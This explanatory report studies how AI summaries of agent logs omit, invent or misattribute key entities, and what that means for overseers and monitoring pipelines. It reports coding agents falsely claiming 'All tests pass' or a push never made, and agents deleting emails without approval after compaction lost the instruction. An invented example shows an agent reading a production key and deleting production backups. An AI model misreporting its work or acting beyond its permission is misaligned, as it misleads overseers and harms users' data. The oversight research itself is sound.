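# Checking that AI summaries keep key entities before overseers rely on them

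## How summaries come between overseers and the record

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, open files, send messages and hand parts of a job to other agents. The software around the agent logs each step. Someone later has to decide whether the agent did what its users wanted and nothing harmful, and often works from a summary of the log that another model wrote. People use model-written summaries of chat histories and long documents in a similar way. A summary saves hours of reading, but it can omit the one account, file or number the decision depends on, or include one that was never in the original. A reader who has only the summary cannot detect either error.

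The *source record* is the full log, transcript or document that a summary describes. The *overseer* is the person or AI monitor who uses the summary to make a decision. An *entity* is a specific thing named in a text, such as a person, account, file, host, tool, amount, count or date. Most entities in a long log hardly matter. A *key entity* is one that could change the overseer's decision if the summary omitted or altered it, such as the one file that holds a password among a thousand harmless ones.

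### Why overseers read summaries

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses a "time horizon" to describe the length of task that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these hours measure how long a human expert would take, not how long the agent runs, and an agent may finish much sooner. An overseer may therefore have more than three working days' worth of skilled work to review after a single morning.

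Agent logs can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, examined a run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn a research brief into a finished machine-learning paper. The main agent made about 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. Together they produced almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. If this were all ordinary prose, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around 650 hours to read it. At thirty tokens to a line, even a run a tenth as long would fill more than 40,000 lines.

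Reviewing a transcript takes subject expertise as well as time, because the reviewer has to connect events that lie far apart in it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts and the pace of new models. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) starts from the same difficulty for users, who may be unable to follow what an agent does when they delegate long coding or research tasks to it.

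The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work. They glanced at a run now and then, took an unusually long one as a hint of trouble, and otherwise relied on reviewing the final output. According to the paper, this may be because they delegated small, mostly simple tasks, for which reviewing the result was enough. This reason applies less as tasks grow. After a day-long run, part of what the reviewer has to look at may well be the agent's own summary of its work.

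### Anthropic's hierarchical summarization

In February 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, an early and detailed description of oversight by summary by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues. Four months earlier, Anthropic had released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it wanted to know whether customers were abusing this ability. Ordinary safety classifiers were poorly suited to the problem because they score one exchange at a time. A request to click a button on a website might come from somebody testing the page or from somebody running a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single exchange does not show which. Classifiers also look only for the harms that their designers thought of. The system described in the paper dealt with both problems by summarizing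 twice.

In the first stage, a model summarizes one interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's response to it. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of mixed text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens of text in a set structure, covering what the user intended, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. A 300-token summary of a 200,000-token interaction has one token for roughly every 670 in the original.

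Hundreds of these short summaries fit into a single context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the second stage, a model reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. The usage summary breaks the user's activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a person can look at them.

Reviewers cannot tell from summaries alone where to start, so Anthropic added definitions and examples of each harm tier to the summarizer's instructions. The summarizer assigns a tier, which reviewers use to decide which reports to read. Anthropic also instructs the summarizer to flag overtly harmful activity that the definitions do not cover. In at least one case, this led the system to flag attempts to buy precursors and components for explosives.

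In the last step, a human reviewer reads the usage summary and, if they agree that it points to a violation, opens the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Anthropic then measured the harm tiers against these human judgments and adjusted the summarizer's instructions to improve the match.

The order of these steps matters because reviewers read the usage summary before they open any interactions. The random sample protects a user whose summary makes them look worse than they are, since the reviewer sees ordinary interactions next to the cited ones. But if the summary makes a harmful user look innocent, the routine gives the reviewer no reason to open anything. The second-stage model can't recover an incriminating detail that the first stage dropped, since it works from the short summaries. The measurement of the harm tiers probably has the same weakness, because the human judgments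 behind it also began with a reading of the summary. Anthropic also ran conventional classifiers, so some of these users could have been found another way.

Much therefore depended on the first-stage summaries, and Anthropic checked those by hand. Members of its Safeguards team compared summaries with the original prompts and responses, which came from real use and from staged attacks by Anthropic staff. They rated each summary for accuracy (no made-up content) and completeness (all the important aspects present) as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". "Mostly" allowed for minor deficiencies, "Partially" meant major ones, and "No" meant misleading content or missing critical information. They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

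Those percentages are dated, because the summarizer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations behind current models, and the material was single customer interactions rather than day-long runs by teams of agents. But errors still accumulate when summaries are built from other summaries. If a usage summary draws on 300 interaction summaries and the errors are spread evenly, about 12 of the 300 will be too inaccurate and 6 too incomplete. Most such errors won't affect the overall picture, because a click farm shows up in hundreds of interactions and can still be detected if a few are summarized badly. A single theft, however, shows up in only one interaction, so one bad summary could hide it. Sumers and colleagues found usage summaries highly reliable as indicators of usage patterns, which is a claim about cases like the click farm.

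### Monitoring by summary in 2026

Companies have since applied similar methods to their own agents. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which AI monitors read transcripts of what agents inside the company have already done, and human reviewers examine whatever the monitors flag. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the action and does not block it.

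Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview gives figures for one such pipeline. Monitors built on another Claude model, Opus 4.6, scan a large part of the company's internal agent traffic. A second stage discards 95% of their flags as common kinds of false positive, and hierarchical summarization then brings around 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher's attention. Researchers also read roughly 50 transcripts a week by hand. To test the second stage, Anthropic added five transcripts of staged misbehaviour to one day's traffic, and four of them surfaced. Five transcripts are too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, and the company acknowledges that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

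The same report also describes a more everyday problem than a staged attack. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first-stage monitor flagged both exchanges, but the pipeline surfaced neither. Anthropic attributes this to the second stage's emphasis on high-risk pathways and says it would have liked to see the incidents. The likely fault was therefore in selecting what to pass on, and there is no sign that any summary misdescribed the deletions. Researchers who relied on the pipeline's output would still have missed them, just as they would if a summary had left them out.

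Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended this kind of offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. For conversations with Claude, the company has also introduced a self-assessment that is much shorter than a summary. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a brief instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of request it is, and whether Claude refused, and adds a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure how well the method selects conversations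 for review, not the accuracy of the explanation, which could name the wrong file even when the score is right.

*Transect*, a paper and software package, instead lets reviewers check interpretations against the record. It divides a run into phases, has models label them, and links every label and event to the turns it came from. But the links help only reviewers who know to follow them, and a label can be true but misleading. For example, the package classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that a sub-agent may have done something else.

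### A worked example: the backup log

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A company keeps its backups in cloud storage containers called buckets, and each file in a bucket is called an object. The prefix "stg" marks staging, the company's test environment, and "prd" marks production, the systems its customers depend on. An operator asks an agent to delete old backups from the bucket stg-backups-eu. The agent deletes them, but it also takes actions beyond the request. Another model then summarizes the agent's log for the overseer.

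| In the log | In the summary |
|---|---|
| Agent deletes 187 objects from stg-backups-eu | 187 objects deleted from stg-backups-eu |
| Agent reads /home/deploy/prod.key | (nothing) |
| Agent deletes 14 objects from prd-backups-eu | 14 objects deleted from stg-backups-us |
| Agent runs a restore test, which fails | Restore test passed |
| Agent emails ops@example.com | ops@example.com emailed |

The agent opened what looks like a production credential and destroyed production backups, and the one test that might have offered some reassurance failed. The company should be replacing the key and finding out what it can still restore. An overseer who reads only the right-hand column would think that the agent finished the job, that the backups still work, and that the only apparent mistake was straying into a second test bucket, which deserves a question but hardly an alarm. An overseer who followed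 up on that mistake would look in stg-backups-us, where the agent deleted nothing.

The bucket stg-backups-us is an *invented entity*, an entity in the summary that the source record neither contains nor implies. A total of 201 deleted objects would not be an invented entity, even though that number appears nowhere in the log, because the log implies it through the counts of 187 and 14.

The file /home/deploy/prod.key and the bucket prd-backups-eu are *dropped entities*, meaning key entities in the source record that the summary leaves out. A suspicious reader can look up the invented bucket, but nothing in the summary shows that these two entities are missing.

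The summary ties the count of 14 to the wrong bucket. The count is a *misattributed entity*, one that is in the source record but that the summary ties to the wrong action, actor or value. The summary also gives a false outcome for the restore test, with no wrong name or number, by replacing one ordinary word with another. That word may encourage the overseer to close the file more than anything else in the summary.

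### Measuring a summary against its source

These errors involve two separate standards, *faithfulness* and *coverage*. A summary is faithful if the source record supports everything in it, and it has good coverage if it contains what it needs to contain. Anthropic's raters judged much the same two qualities under the names accuracy and completeness. A summary can be perfectly faithful and still fail on coverage. For example, the backup log supports theelliptical summary "ops@example.com emailed", but that summary alone is useless to the overseer. Coverage is also harder to define, because what a summary needs to contain depends on the decision it serves. A security reviewer would need to know about the key file, while an accountant tallying storage costs would not.

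Each standard has a simple numerical measure for entities. *Source precision* is the share of the summary's entities that appear in the source record. The backup summary has five names and numbers (187, stg-backups-eu, 14, stg-backups-us and the email address), and four of them are in the log, so its precision is 80%. *Key-entity recall* is the share of the source record's key entities that appear in the summary. If the key entities are the two counts, the two real buckets, the key file and the email address, the summary includes four of the six, so its recall is 67%. The summary is disastrous, but neither score is low enough to show it. The 14 counts as a match in both scores because neither depends on which bucket it belongs to, and neither score reflects the restore test.

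A *deterministic check* is a fixed rule or program that compares a summary with its source and always gives the same result for the same pair. One such check might extract every string in the summary that looks like a bucket name, file path, email address or number, and search the log for each. It would flag stg-backups-us in a fraction of a second but would not flag the restore test, because it has no rule about outcomes.

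A *model judge* is a trained model that reads the source and summary and gives a verdict on faithfulness or coverage. It can detect that "passed" contradicts a failed test however the log words the failure, but it may also miss the contradiction or return a different verdict on a second run. *Transect* divides transcript analysis in a similar way, between "structural" scanners, which extract recorded events without calling a model, and "judged" scanners, which use models to classify behaviour. Pilditch and colleagues caution that when a model in a judged scanner repeats its verdict, or several models agree, this is evidence that the verdict is stable, but showing that it is correct requires comparing it with some ground truth, usually an expert's validated judgment. The same caution applies equally to judges of summaries.

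Either kind of check can also flag a sound summary. A program that searches the log for "201" will not find it and will flag the total, even though any reader could confirm it by adding two numbers. The share of sound summaries that a check flags is its *false-alarm rate*. Every false alarm sends an overseer back to the log that the summary was supposed to save them from reading.

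## What AI summaries leave out or make up, and which errors matter most

The backup summary is invented, and its five lines contain more errors than most real summaries would. The error rate in real summaries depends on the kind of text, who wrote the summary and, to a surprising degree, how strict the definition of an error is. Researchers have published error counts for coding agents' reports, incident logs, clinical notes and compressed conversations. Hardly any of these summaries were written for overseers, so applying the figures to oversight requires some care.

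### Coding agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes the developer a short message about what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working in their own code repositories. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. For each of 5,115 sessions, they had a language model split the final message into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log and counted the unmatched actions. The average message covered 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message made four claims.

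The omission rate sounds worse than it is because each claim can match only one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. If an agent edits twelve configuration files and reports this in one sentence, the measure counts one edit as covered and eleven as omitted, even though the sentence would mislead nobody. The rate probably reflects how short the reports are at least as much as any concealment, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that length explains part of it.

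They also measured how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored each list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that are correct with the share of real actions that are listed. The mean score was 0.20. Length also limits this score, since a reader who correctly listed four of 59 actions and nothing else would get only 0.13. Even with a perfect score, a reader would know only the types of action, for example that the agent had run some commands but not what any of them deleted.

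The bigger concern for an overseer is that the reports were about equally thin whether or not the session went well. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions, so a thin report is not a warning sign. The omission rate also gives every action the same weight, so omitting an irreversible command, such as a recursive deletion, counts no more than omitting a file read. About 0.3% of the actions in the collection matched a pattern for irreversible commands.

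Some reports also contained false claims. Checking claims by hand, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found "All tests pass" at the end of a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run a test. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contains no push command. Others gave figures, such as 39 modified files, that the researchers could not confirm from the log. About a third of all claims concerned outcomes. The share of these that is false is unknown, because a model judged the claims and its labels often differed from the hand coding.

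When agents did what they had planned, their reports followed the log. The further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the original plan (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). The comparison used only the order of action types, so it doesn't show that the reports contained false statements or that the agents meant to mislead. Still, the reports give overseers the least help in finding where an agent left its plan when the agent departed from it the most.

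A separate summarizer has no plan of its own to rely on, and an overseer can instruct it to list every deletion. But it also reads the agent's final message, which is part of the log. If that message includes "All tests pass", the summarizer may copy the claim even if it is false, and anyone who checks the summary against the log will find the same words there.

### Incident logs

*SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests how well models summarize logs that they did not produce. The researchers, who work at the monitoring company Dynatrace, collected 90 public reports that engineers wrote after real system failures. They used a language model to help generate an artificial log for each failure, with an average length of 56,000 lines. The tested model can search the log with a Python interpreter and must write a summary with a phase-by-phase timeline, a diagnosis and the supporting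 evidence. Two model judges then compare its summary with a reference summary.

GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 14 models, at 0.73 out of 1, just below the 0.75 that Iakovlev and colleagues treat as a reliable reconstruction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and the weakest model 0.06. The best models scored close to the maximum for diagnosis, but only about 0.7 to 0.8 for the timeline and for backing their claims with log evidence. In the GPT-5.4 summaries with the weakest evidence, the model had mainly omitted or misread critical evidence.

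So these models usually explain what happened correctly but leave out some of the details. That may be enough for an engineer who needs to know which service to restart, but an overseer needs the details to decide whether to believe the explanation. The diagnosis scores may also overstate how useful the models are for oversight, because each log is built around one failure and the models are told to explain it. In the backup log, the agent mainly deletes files. A single line shows it reading the production key, and a model can explain the deletions perfectly without mentioning that line.

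The scores are somewhat uncertain. The artificial logs contain less noise than those from a real production system, and the judges see only the reference summary, not the log. One judge sometimes marked a summary down for harmless extra details. The models are no longer the newest, so current ones would probably score higher.

### Clinical notes

Medicine has the most careful audits, because doctors act on what is in a patient's notes. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician is supposed to correct and sign. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) tested two commercial scribes by having trainee doctors read 11 scripted consultations to them and then check the drafts. Of the 44 notes, 31 contained errors, 127 in total. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while additions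 made up 4% and 11%.

Biro and colleagues suspect that omissions are also the hardest errors for a clinician to catch. The clinician can recognise a wrong statement on the page, but has to remember what somebody said in the room to notice that it is missing. An overseer is in a worse position because they have never seen the log and so have nothing to remember.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that other audits put the share of omissions as high as 86%, while its own census of three commercial scribes found 23%. The researchers ran the same 142 consultations, most of them recordings of real or acted encounters, through all three products and collected 565 notes. A model checked every note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded the less important ones and gave the remaining 5,898 to two models, which were told to refute each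 one if they defensibly could. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3% of all notes). A physician on the research team checked 21 of these errors and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

The scribes had no access to patient records, and some of the details they invented were ones a record would have supplied. When one patient's name was inaudible on the recording, the note called the patient "Gemzar", which is a chemotherapy drug. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with a verified failure falls to 24.8%.

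A larger uncertainty comes from the review itself. Fox and colleagues had a model review a sample of the candidate errors, changing only its instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. This could explain much of the disagreement between audits. The same uncertainty applies to oversight. Anthropic's raters judged 98% of interaction summaries to be at least "Mostly" complete, a figure that depended on which losses they considered minor.

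Wrong entries can outnumber omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe using video and sound filled in data fields for simulated medication histories. It made 46 errors in 2,160 data points. Ten were omissions and 36 were wrong entries, including nine wrong dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. The video must have helped reduce omissions, and the fixed fields probably did too, since an empty field is easy to notice. An overseer who requires a form instead of free prose may get fewer omissions, and can then expect wrong values to make up more of the remaining errors.

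### When the reader of the summary has to act

AI systems also write summaries for their own use. When a conversation or an agent's run approaches the limit of the context window, the software replaces the older history with a summary, and the model continues from there. Developers call this *compaction*. The model then has to make decisions from a summary instead of the record, much as an overseer does. Researchers can observe what the model does next, so compaction is a good place to look for omissions that change decisions.

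Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000, and then asked about individual facts. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly and said it did not have the information for the other 60%, so it gave no wrong answers. The summary had one and a half characters per fact, too few to hold them all, so the loss rate mostly reflects the severity of the compression. Claude's honesty about the gaps is encouraging, but it admitted to them only because somebody asked about each fact by name, and an overseer cannot ask about a file they have never heard of.

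In another experiment, Zahn and Chana planted 20 project rules in a long conversation, such as deploying only to data centres in the EU, and repeatedly compacted it into a summary. The summary preserved 91% of the rules after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. Nobody asked the model what it had lost in this experiment, and it kept working with full confidence while breaking the missing rules. Hierarchical summarization resembles the second round because it also summarizes summaries, though a reader of many separate summaries may not lose details at the same rate.

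#### The deleted emails

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of an omission changing a decision. The researchers asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

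The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where it was still there (8%). These two groups might have differed in other ways, so a rerun of the sessions gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues used the same summaries and the same mailbox but restated the instruction in the next message, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore accounted for more than half of the violations, but the remaining 13 show that the agent does not always obey the instruction even when it has it.

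They call an instruction like this a *side constraint* because it limits how the agent may pursue the task's goal without changing the goal. To measure how often such constraints disappear, they inserted 15 of them, one at a time, into 50 long histories in each of three settings (chat, tool use and online research). The compactors they tested kept 17% of the constraints on average. Retention varied widely, and for GPT-5.4-mini it ranged from 6.7% to 98%. Constraints were kept more often when the history was short, when they came near its end, or when the user marked them as important. Rules about how to reach an answer were kept least often.

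Some of these tests are harsh. The researchers built each chat history by joining about 128 conversations on similar topics and placed the constraint at the very beginning, where even a careful human assistant might assume it had lapsed. But they also tested 126 constraints that were already in real requests for software changes, each with the record of a coding agent's work on that request. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of those. A separate program that only collects constraints did far better.

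#### Evidence the other way

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be less alarmed in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran stronger models on tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper's results or rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, showed no measurable difference in scores between compacting early and often and compacting late and rarely. The agents could reread most of what they needed from files on disk.

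The same researchers also found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge, far more than the earlier 17%. The difference comes partly from the models and partly from the definition, because Salle and colleagues also count product requirements as constraints. The summaries lost only 6.2% of the feature requirements, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent should leave alone. For limits of this last kind, the loss rate in real sessions is therefore probably closer to one in three than to five in six, though the sample is small.

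Summaries also left out rules in a task about rebuilding programs. The task's instructions contain three rules against cheating, which forbid copying the original program, using the internet and building on the original's code. On average, the first summary lacked about one of the three rules and the tenth lacked about two, even though the summarizing model was explicitly told to keep constraints. Summaries by Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5 rules on average, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7. The missing rules do not explain why agents cheated in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary was written.

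Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing such a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions. A summarizer working for an overseer has a different job, and it can read the full log, which still contains the user's original words after the agent's context has lost them. But a summary that follows the task's progress is still likely to favour the same material, and it may describe a deletion accurately without mentioning that the user had forbidden it.

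### Agreeing on what is important

Before anyone can check a summary for key entities, people or models have to agree on which entities qualify, and without help they hardly do. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the scribe census, had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

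κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two graders would agree on 40% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.67. If they agree on 51%, it is 0.18, which is the kappa the two models reached.

The researchers then wrote a rubric with three grades. An error is *critical* if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, *supporting* if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and *peripheral* if it has no plausible consequence. With this rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. The improvement can't be credited entirely to the rubric, because the graders and the items also changed. The first two models were successive versions from one family and graded 171 details, while the second two came from different families and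 graded 683. Models from the same family would be expected to agree more easily, so the change of graders probably didn't cause the improvement, but the change of items might have contributed.

In two blind checks on findings from the census, clinicians gave the same grade as the rubric in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. When they differed, one clinician tended to grade higher and the other lower. The rubric is therefore good enough for separating critical findings from peripheral ones, but less so for deciding borderline cases.

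The rubric adapts easily to oversight, where an entity is critical if losing it could change whether the overseer approves the work, stops the agent or opens the log. Nobody has shown that graders of agent logs would agree with each other as closely as graders of clinical notes do, and they may not, because doctors share long training in what counts as dangerous. A company could make its grades more consistent by writing down its own examples, including routine ones, before grading starts.

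### The harm of invented and omitted content

Few studies assess the harm that an error in a summary could cause. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarization research, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed potential harm to patients. The largest set of harm ratings comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Fifty doctors used a platform called CREOLA to compare 450 AI-written notes, sentence by sentence, with the consultation transcripts. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, a criterion close to the definition of a key entity.

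In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried out an AI scribe and reviewed 356 draft notes from their own clinics. They rated each type of error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do, with 4 and 5 meaning serious or imminent risk.

| | Invented content | Of which serious | Omitted content | Of which serious |
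|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 191 sentences | 84 (44%) | 1,712 sentences | 286 (17%) |
| Taylor and colleagues | 41 notes | 9 (22%) | 64 notes | 7 (11%) |

In both studies, an invention was at least twice as likely as an omission to be serious. But omissions were so much more common in the CREOLA notes that they led to more than three times as many major errors as inventions did. In the Davis notes, the two kinds led to about the same number of serious errors. The Davis physicians were working from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions that they would have found by checking a transcript.

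Smaller studies roughly agree with these findings. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, applied the CREOLA criteria and classed 10 of 19 inventions and the only omission as major. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covered 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average doesn't rule out rare harmful errors, and an overseer's job is largely to find those.

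The relative harm of inventions and omissions may also be different in oversight. An invented diagnosis is dangerous because a doctor may treat it. If a summary contains an invented theft, the overseer will probably open the log, find nothing and lose an hour, but if it omits a real theft, the overseer has no reason to open the log. Invented reassurance, such as a false "Restore test passed", can still do as much damage as any omission. This argument doesn't rest on measurements, but it suggests that the clinical figures understate how much omissions matter to overseers.

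The summarizer's instructions can change these numbers considerably. Asgari and colleagues tried several prompts on the same 25 consultations. One of their better prompts told the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies and to preserve quantities. Compared with an earlier version, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. When they had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose to 47 and major inventions to 25.

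### Which details matter most

In the scribe census, the two reviewing models and a tie-breaker rated the importance of each verified error, and Fox and colleagues grouped the errors by subject. Ten of their 17 groups are enough to show the pattern.

| Error in the note | Verified findings | High importance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated diagnosis missing | 53 | 52 (98%) |
| Treatment options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 13 (93%) |
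| Patient's account in a remote consultation recorded as a physical examination | 42 | 33 (79%) |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 21 (66%) |
| Allergies or medication missing or wrong | 111 | 71 (64%) |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | 49 (53%) |
| Diabetes test values distorted | 21 | 6 (29%) |
| Family illness attached to the wrong relative | 18 | 4 (22%) |
| "Yesterday" and the like turned into invented dates | 44 | 2 (5%) |
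| Year invented for a vague onset | 21 | 0 (0%) |

Errors about what somebody decided or did rank near the top, and errors about when something happened rank at the bottom. These numbers are rough because one mistake could produce several findings, and all 18 errors about relatives come from a single consultation. The ratings also came from models, which rated only 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important, while 12 were critical under the written clinical rubric.

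There seems to be no comparable breakdown for agent logs, so a ranking of errors for oversight has to rely on evidence from medicine and compaction where it applies, and on argument elsewhere.

| Rank | Kind of entity | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target of an action | The bucket that the agent emptied | Clinical data by analogy, and argument |
| 2 | Permission or limit | "Delete only from staging" | Compaction experiments |
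| 3 | Actor | The sub-agent or account responsible | Mostly argument |
| 4 | Amount | 14 objects, or $9,000 | Mixed clinical data, and argument |
| 5 | Time | 02:10 on Tuesday | Clinical data, with an exception |
| 6 | Background detail | The version of the backup software | Clinical data, and the definition itself |

The target comes first because it usually determines whether an action was harmless. Deleting 14 objects is routine in one bucket and a disaster in another. The nearest clinical equivalent is the drug in a prescription. In the census, errors about medication and allergies were the most numerous group, and most of them were important. One note changed ibuprofen to nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Extending this evidence to buckets and files is an argument by analogy. The targets of irreversible actions deserve the most attention.

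The best direct evidence is for the importance of limits, since restating a single limit more than halved the number of sessions in which the agent deleted emails. That agent was not an overseer, but like an overseer, it had to act on a summary. Limits still rank second, behind the target of an action, because an overseer can often find limits in the original request or in company policy, whereas the target may appear only in the log. If users add limits in the middle of a long run, those limits are no longer easier to find elsewhere, so limits and targets rank equally first.

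The main reason to keep the actor in a summary is the way agents now work. With one agent, there is seldom any doubt about who did something. In a run with 79 sub-agents, like the one Pilditch and colleagues examined, the overseer needs to know which of them to stop and whose access to revoke. The clinical data are of little help in judging how much errors about the actor matter. About half of the invented patient identities were important, but a patient is the person the note is about, rather than the person who acted.

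Amounts matter when they cross a threshold. In the census, a note gave half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and the Davis physicians rated a wrong dose in a treatment plan 4 for severity, but most of the distorted diabetes values were not very important. An overseer would hardly care whether an agent had deleted 14 objects or 15, but would care whether it had deleted 14 or 14,000. Times rank low on the clinical evidence, but the order of two events can be decisive. If an agent read a file an hour before it received permission, the two timestamps are the only evidence that it acted without permission. Background detail ranks last almost by definition. In the CREOLA figures, doctors classed 83% of the omissions as minor.

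Under this ranking, the summary of the backup log does worse than its key-entity recall of 67%. Four of the six key entities are targets: the two real buckets, the key file and the address that received an email. The summary kept two of these, so its recall for targets is 50%. Excluding the routine email to the company's own staff, it kept one target in three, the test bucket that the operator had asked the agent to clean up. It also kept both counts, which matter much less.

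The limit in this case is the operator's request, which covered only stg-backups-eu. An overseer has to know this to see that a second bucket is outside the request. There was only one agent, so the actor is clear. Time could matter more than its rank suggests, because if the restore test ran before the agent deleted the production backups, even a genuine pass would not show that the remaining backups can be restored.

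The ranking doesn't cover the failed test, because it ranks entities and "failed" is an outcome. The clinical data suggest that the failed test belongs near the top, since most of the scribes' confusions between a planned test and a completed one, or between an option and a prescription, were important. A list of key entities for an overseer should therefore pair each target with what happened to it. For this log, the first three entries would be "prd-backups-eu, 14 objects deleted", "/home/deploy/prod.key, read" and "restore test, failed".

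## Checking that what the summary names is in the source

The invented bucket is the easiest error in the backup summary for a program to find. The program extracts the names and numbers from the summary, puts them into a standard form, looks each one up in the log and flags those it can't find. This doesn't require understanding the log or knowing what matters to the overseer. Each step can go wrong, and the hardest part is deciding what counts as a match.

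### Extracting the entities

Many entities in an agent log have a fixed format. An ordinary IP address is four numbers separated by dots. A SHA-1 hash, a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, is 40 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. A program can find such strings with a *regular expression*, which describes a pattern of characters. Security analysts have long used regular expressions to collect the addresses, hashes and links that reports mention as signs of an attack.

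*The Rise of GoodFATR* (Caballero, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes an extractor for 41 types of these strings. It finds candidates with regular expressions, then uses a separate function for each type to test whether they are genuine. For example, bank account numbers and blockchain addresses contain a checksum, which the function can recompute but a regular expression can't.

The same researchers compared their extractor with seven other open-source tools on 4,420 reports, treating the tools' majority vote as the correct answer. Theirs was the most accurate on 11 of the 13 types that several tools could extract. They warn that small differences between two patterns for the same type can change the results significantly. Two of the tools also had patterns that could make the program hang on a specially crafted string. That risk is more serious in oversight, where the agent may have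 written part of the text that the program searches.

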